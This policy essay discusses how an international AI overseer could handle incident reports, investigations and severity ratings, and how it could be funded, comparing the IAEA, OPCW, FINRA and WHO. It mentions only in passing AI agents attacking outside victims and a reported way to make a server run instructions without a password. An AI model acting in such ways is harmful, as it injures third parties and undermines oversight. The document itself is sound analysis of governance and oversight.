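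A government that reports quickly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. This gave the next government to find a variant a reason to delay reporting it. AI regulators could create the same incentive if they suspended a developer's products whenever it reported an incident. Members of an overseer could promise not to punish prompt reports, but frightened governments imposed travel restrictions even though they were already supposed to avoid unnecessary ones under the health regulations.

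### Confidential reports and near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after misunderstanding an instruction similar to the one the TWA crew received. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

In 1975 the FAA set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not protected. NASA has received more than two million reports.

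The new AI laws in California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws but don't protect them from enforcers. Both states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. But New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. A developer that isn't sure whether something counts as an incident therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

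As in aviation, an overseer could require reports of serious harm and make them available to enforcers, while near-miss reports would go to a separate body without power to punish. Protection from punishment should mainly benefit individual employees. Pilots who report a near miss were usually at risk themselves, whereas a developer may profit from running its agents with too little supervision, and would have less reason to change if it could avoid punishment by filing a report. California already requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and to send those staff monthly updates. But the reports go to the developer's own managers, so the lessons can still stay within one company, as United's warning did.

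### Who investigates

California's office must review the reports that developers send, but the act gives it no power to seize logs or question staff. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose its own outside investigator, METR. Australia's own agencies carried out a rapid review of the Medicare breach, but most of the evidence was on a foreign company's servers.

In aviation, the country where an accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the one that oversees its operator, can each send a representative. The investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led the Medicare inquiry, and the United States would have taken part and had OpenAI hand over its records.

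The rule works less well when an agent attacks victims in thirty countries at once. An international agency could then lead a single inquiry so that the developer didn't face thirty separate ones. Investigators would also need developers to keep complete agent traces, just as airlines must carry flight recorders. OpenAI could reconstruct the events of June only because it had kept the records. Requiring developers to keep traces for at least a year would have covered every case on OpenAI's disclosure page, since the earliest dates from January.

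### Attackers, lawsuits and too many reports

Reports can help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone who read it before the agency fixed the flaw could have tried the same thing. Security researchers usually tell the owner first and publish later, often after 90 days. This works for individual flaws, but a central register of unfixed flaws is itself a target for hackers. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system in which the US cybersecurity agency kept chemical plants' security assessments. An AI overseer could store only a summary centrally and leave the technical details with the developer and the victim, though its staff would then find it harder to notice that two incidents had the same cause.

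Like an outside tester's findings, an incident report could also help a victim sue the developer. New York's act creates no private right to sue over violations, but neither state's reporting rules stop a victim from using a report in a suit under other laws. Federal law keeps the official reports of American accident investigators out of civil suits for damages, which offers a partial model. Victims can still use the underlying facts, so such a rule protects honest reports without hiding the event. It wouldn't fully reassure a developer's lawyers, because a government could still use a confidential report to decide what to investigate.

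The last objection is that a broad definition would produce more reports than the receiver could handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained something reportable, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. American banks, which risk penalties for missing a suspicious payment but rarely for reporting a harmless one, filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, far more than investigators could pursue. Useful warnings can also go unread. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Federal data covering a little over three years before the collision had recorded 15,214 occasions when helicopters and airliners came close to each other there.

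A severity scale would help an overseer sort the reports. Since 1990 the International Nuclear Event Scale has rated events from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Governments are expected to report anything at level 2 or above to the IAEA within 24 hours. An AI overseer could use a similar scale to require immediate reports of successful attacks on outsiders and let developers send minor cases in quarterly batches.

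The weakness of the nuclear scale is that each country rates its own events. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April. Officials had little reliable information at first, but they also had reason to avoid frightening the public. A developer rating its own incidents would have similar reasons to rate them low. The overseer should therefore be able to change a rating and check a random sample of the minor cases against the original traces.

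## Paying for the body

An overseer that examines models and answers incident reports at any hour needs steady money, which established inspection agencies don't always get. In November 2026 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ordered a pause in operations because member states had not paid about a quarter of that year's budget. An AI body's founders could choose among five sources of money, each of which gives somebody influence over the work.

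| Source | Who gains influence | What happens when a payer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions, the dues that each member state must pay | The states with the largest shares | The whole budget shrinks, including the money for inspections |
| Voluntary gifts | Donors, who choose the projects | The donor's projects end, and the staff hired for them leave |
| Compulsory fees from developers | The industry as a whole, by lobbying over the rate | A regulator can fine the developer, or the others pay more |
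| Charges per audit | Developers that want quick audits | Income falls as soon as developers postpone audits |
| An endowment | The founding donor at first, then the trustees | Nothing, unless the investments do badly |

### What comparable bodies spend

The budgets below come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the OPCW's decision adopting its budget (2025), and the other two bodies' published accounts. The FINRA budget and the staff numbers are approximate.

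| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Main payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million in regular budget (2026) | 2,500 (2024) | Member states |
| OPCW | €82.9 million (2026) | 500 (2024) | Member states |
| FINRA | $1.5 billion (2024) | 4,200 (2024) | The firms it regulates |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | British taxpayers |

Verification takes €171.4 million of the IAEA's regular budget and €33.2 million of the OPCW's. The IAEA's plans for 2026 total €759 million, but €188 million of that work still needed donors when the agency published the budget. Salaries and benefits take 74 percent of the IAEA's regular operating budget, so it can't save much quickly without losing staff.

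FINRA spends more than the IAEA and the OPCW together, and the thousands of firms that pay for it can't simply leave.

### Member states that don't pay

Dues are a legal obligation, but an international agency has no way to force a state to pay them. Together, the United States and China owe about 45 percent of the IAEA's budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. In June 2026, the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid (European Union, *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, gave a similar warning in September 2023, when he said that in a month there would be no money for salaries "or for the lights" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

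The agency wants a reserve equal to one-twelfth of its regular budget, about €37 million or one month's spending. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) supports this. American and Chinese dues together cover more than five months of spending, so the reserve would not last long if both countries paid late.

Members can also weaken an agency while paying on time. The IAEA's members refused to raise its budget for 2026 and 2027 in line with prices, which the agency's own formula expected to rise by 3.8 percent a year. If they do, the same money will buy

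1 − 1/1.038² ≈ 7 percent

less in 2027 than in 2025. The OPCW's members froze its budget too, and cut its inspections of chemical plants from 241 a year to 210 for 2026. India objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the organisation could afford all 241 within the frozen budget.

The OPCW then ran short of cash because its largest payer, the United States, had not paid its full dues for 2026 (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The unpaid dues came to about €20 million (Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026), more than twice what the organisation aims to keep in reserve. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, ordered all branches to pause operational work from 1 December.

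Koblentz (2026) explains in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the pause may delay the destruction of the Assad regime's leftover chemical weapons in Syria, where a new government has been helping inspectors. The United States has no obvious reason to want that work to stop. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had described two leading non-proliferation agencies as directly advancing American national security. An AI agency could lose its American funding in the same way, even if nobody in Washington objected to its inspections.

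The UN has the same problem on a larger scale. It cut its regular budget for 2026 by about 7 percent, to $3.45 billion, and abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January (Navarro, 2026, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*). The previous September, it had borrowed $250 million from its reserve to pay staff, and it later took $130 million from the accounts of closed tribunals. It also asked its peacekeeping missions to send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. In July 2026, officials still feared that the money would run out by the end of August (Louis, 2026, *UN risks going broke by August end*).

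The United States accounts for around 95 percent of the arrears on the UN's regular budget. It paid $827 million in September 2026 but, by the UN's count, still owed roughly $4.2 billion to the regular and peacekeeping budgets. Washington says the true figure is much lower. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports that the United States has withheld about $153 million over policy disagreements and has left dozens of UN and other international bodies.

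Until this summer, an accounting rule made late payment even more damaging. The UN had to credit members for any unspent part of its budget, even money it had never received. Suppose the budget is $100 and a state that owes $22 doesn't pay in time. The UN spends only $78, records $22 as unspent, and takes $22 off members' total dues for the next year. It can then bill members only $78 for another $100 of work. Navarro cites an estimate of nearly $300 million in such credits for 2026. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June (Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026)). An AI body should credit members only for unspent money it has received.

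Large debtors can also gain from not paying. The United States fell far behind on its UN dues in the 1990s, and in December 2000 the other members cut its share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent as part of a deal to get it to pay. Under the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, but this penalty has not prevented the present arrears. An AI agency could instead cap every state's share at, say, 10 percent. Other members would have to pay more, but no single government could stop the inspections by withholding its contribution.

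### A budget for 200 evaluators

An AI overseer would have an expense that the older agencies barely have, because its staff would use a lot of AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If 200 evaluators used as much on 250 working days a year, they would need

200 × 250 × $2,400 = $120 million

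a year for AI alone. The other figures in this budget are assumptions. The salary for evaluators lies between what governments and developers pay, and includes pensions and other benefits.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | As above | $120 million |
| Evaluators | 200 at $350,000 each | $70 million |
| Lawyers, security staff and administrators | 100 at $150,000 each | $15 million |
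| Secure facilities | Three sites at $10 million each | $30 million |
| Total | | $235 million |

That total is roughly half the IAEA's regular budget, for a body with about an eighth of the IAEA's staff. It depends mostly on how much AI the evaluators use. If they used a quarter as much as OpenAI's researchers do, the total would fall to $145 million. A bulk discount would also lower it.

The AI bill could easily be higher, too. A budget has to cover average use, which a few very heavy users can pull far above the median. Evaluators may also need to run the same test thousands of times to find a rare failure. The budget leaves out chips for retraining open models, inspections of data centres, and any fund to compensate outsiders if a test goes wrong.

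### Charging the developers

Developers are an obvious source for this money, since they create the risk and have grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. Four such quarters would make $68 billion, and a levy of 0.1 percent would raise

0.001 × $68 billion = $68 million

a year. This would cover 57 percent of the evaluators' AI use, or 29 percent of the whole budget. To cover everything, a 0.1 percent levy would need developers with $235 billion in annual revenue between them, or about three and a half times Anthropic's.

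The levy calculation counts only Anthropic, so it understates what an industry-wide levy could raise. It also assumes that Anthropic's revenue stays level, although it was only $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. At that level of revenue, the levy would have raised $5.6 million a year. An agency can't plan around an income that grows twelvefold in a year and might fall just as fast in a slump. It would do better to set its budget first and then adjust the levy rate each year to raise that amount.

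Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use, or gives its weights away, may have little AI revenue to tax. Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from its advertising revenue. The body's founders could charge for training compute instead, which the body would want to measure anyway, but this would give developers another reason to hide a training run. The most practical compromise would probably be a minimum fee for anyone who trains above a compute threshold, plus a charge based on revenue.

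A regulator can charge compulsory fees without becoming dependent on the firms that pay them. American nuclear operators pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more than $5 million a year for each reactor, and industry fees cover nearly all of its budget. But the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the commission may spend. An operator that dislikes an inspection can't punish the inspectors by paying less, although the industry can still lobby Congress to cut the commission's budget.

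No international treasury exists to collect a levy on AI developers. If each host state collected the levy and forwarded it, the state could withhold the money, as it can withhold dues. A treaty could instead have developers pay the overseer directly and require every member state to make payment a condition of selling AI in its market. A developer that stopped paying would then lose its customers in all those countries, even if its own government supported it.

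Members of a self-regulatory body would fund its evaluators with no government in between. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public governors more board seats than industry representatives. Critics still worry that the public governors' own interests can move the board away from public priorities over time. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of standard-setting to avoid this. Developers could fund the shared testing tools through a body such as MLCommons, an existing AI engineering group.

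Per-audit fees would raise much less. A moderately thorough audit costs roughly $1 million, so even if the overseer kept the entire fee, ten audits a year would bring in $10 million, which might pay for an accreditation office.

Fees also encourage haste. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee for each new drug application, now more than $4 million in most cases. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later. The quality of the decisions seems to have suffered even though companies had paid only for speed and not for approval. An AI body that charged per audit should let its evaluators extend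 a deadline without losing the fee.

### Staff pay and free computing

Even a body with enough money would struggle to hire the right people. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised salaries of up to £145,000 for its most senior technical staff, which is very high for the British civil service. Most American civil servants could not earn more than about $195,000. The IAEA pays a mid-career specialist roughly $130,000 to $150,000, usually tax-free.

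Developers often advertised salaries starting at around $300,000 for comparable researchers, and shares can be worth far more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An overseer would need another $300 million a year to match that for 200 evaluators, more than the entire budget above.

Public bodies can't outbid AI developers for staff, but some people will accept lower pay for early access to every developer's models and a chance to influence how governments respond. Many will not stay long. The IAEA and the OPCW already plan for turnover by limiting most professional staff to about seven years. An AI body might have to plan for stays of two or three years. It would probably also have to pay evaluators during any waiting period before they joined a developer they had examined, because few people can go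 a year without a salary. The budget above doesn't include this cost either.

Developers could also lend staff to the body at no charge. But these staff would expect to return to a developer with a stake in the findings, so they should help build tools rather than judge models.

Free use of AI is a more tempting gift. The evaluator METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. If developers gave an overseer all the AI in the budget above, they would supply 51 percent of what it needs. A developer could then suddenly reduce the overseer's capacity by ending free access, without refusing an inspection or breaking a promise.

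Credits also usually work only on the donor's own systems. Evaluators would get used to the tools of one company they examine, and that company might be able to read their prompts and learn what the next test contains. The overseer should require free access to any model it is testing, since this is part of the inspection. It should pay for the models it uses in its own work, spread that use across several suppliers, and run open models on its own machines when the work is sensitive.

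### The WHO's earmarked gifts

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows the risks of relying mainly on gifts. Voluntary contributions make up more than three-quarters of its income, and donors earmark most of them for particular purposes. The Gates Foundation gave about $830 million for 2022 and 2023, roughly a tenth of the total. Well over half of its gifts to the WHO since 2000 have gone to fighting polio. That is a worthy cause, but member states would probably have spent less on it if they had controlled the money. Some countries' health offices also came to depend on polio staff for other work, and those jobs are at risk whenever polio funding falls.

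The IAEA has a smaller version of this problem. Its regular budget for 2026 provides €7.3 million for nuclear security, which includes protecting nuclear material from theft. The agency hoped donors would supply another €43 million, or 85 percent of the total.

Donors could steer an AI overseer by choosing which tests to fund. A developer might pay for tests of biological risk, where its safeguards are good, and give nothing for examining the models it uses internally. A government might pay only for tests of a rival country's models. Even if every test were honest, the overseer would learn little about what its donors chose not to fund.

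In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues gradually until they covered half of the core budget. But dues did not protect the organisation when the United States, its largest contributor, left in January 2026. The WHO cut its two-year budget by about a fifth and planned to lose nearly a quarter of its staff. A body funded by both dues and gifts can lose much of both at once if one country provides a large share of each.

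### A billion dollars from Anthropic

The open letter *An IAEA for AI* (9 June 2026) asks Anthropic to give about $1 billion to found an international verification agency. It is addressed to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, who had argued that the world needs a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. Like the IAEA, the agency would have its own statute, so that a veto in the UN Security Council could not stop it.

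The sum is large for the purpose. It equals nearly 15 years of the 0.1 percent levy on Anthropic, and would pay for the 200-evaluator body for a little over four years. As a permanent endowment it would do much less. If the trustees spent 4 percent a year, it would yield $40 million, about a sixth of the budget. Covering the whole budget would take an endowment of

$235 million ÷ 0.04 ≈ $5.9 billion.

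The letter acknowledges the danger of capture, cites the Gates Foundation's position at the WHO, and says the danger is sharper here because the agency would oversee its own donor. It proposes two safeguards:

1. Every company that wants recognition as a legitimate frontier developer must contribute.
2. Anthropic's money stays in escrow, out of the agency's reach, until a set number of other contributors have joined.

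The contribution requirement prevents a single donor from dominating only if it also fixes how much each contributor pays, although the letter claims that it makes such dominance structurally impossible. If ten other companies joined with $10 million each, they might meet the condition, but Anthropic would still have given $1 billion of $1.1 billion, or 91 percent. To reduce its share to 20 percent, the others would have to give $4 billion. The agreement should therefore release the money in proportion to what others give, and cap any one donor's share.

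Equal payments would not stop the developers from having too much influence as a group. The letter lists "a hand in writing the rules" among the benefits of contributing, which would give the companies under inspection control over what inspectors look for. This is especially risky because the agency would first commission the method for verifying what developers do, work that Nguyen and colleagues would keep free of industry money. A required payment could also keep out small developers, who might sue if their larger rivals had agreed on it.

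The case for the escrow is stronger. Anthropic would not have to pay while its competitors kept their money, and each new contributor would know that the others were serious. But requiring a fixed number of contributors gives the last one strong bargaining power. If the agency needed ten and had nine, the tenth could demand a weaker mandate in return for releasing the billion. A deadline would limit this, and so would releasing part of the money as each contributor joins.

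A gift of this size might be more useful as a reserve than as start-up money. If states paid for the 200-evaluator body on the UN's scale of assessments, the United States and China would together owe about 42 percent of the budget, or $99 million a year. A $1 billion reserve could replace both countries' dues for ten years. Anthropic would give the money once, to trustees it didn't choose, and could not take it back after a bad inspection. The company could still hint at a second gift, so the statute should forbid the agency to accept one from the same developer.
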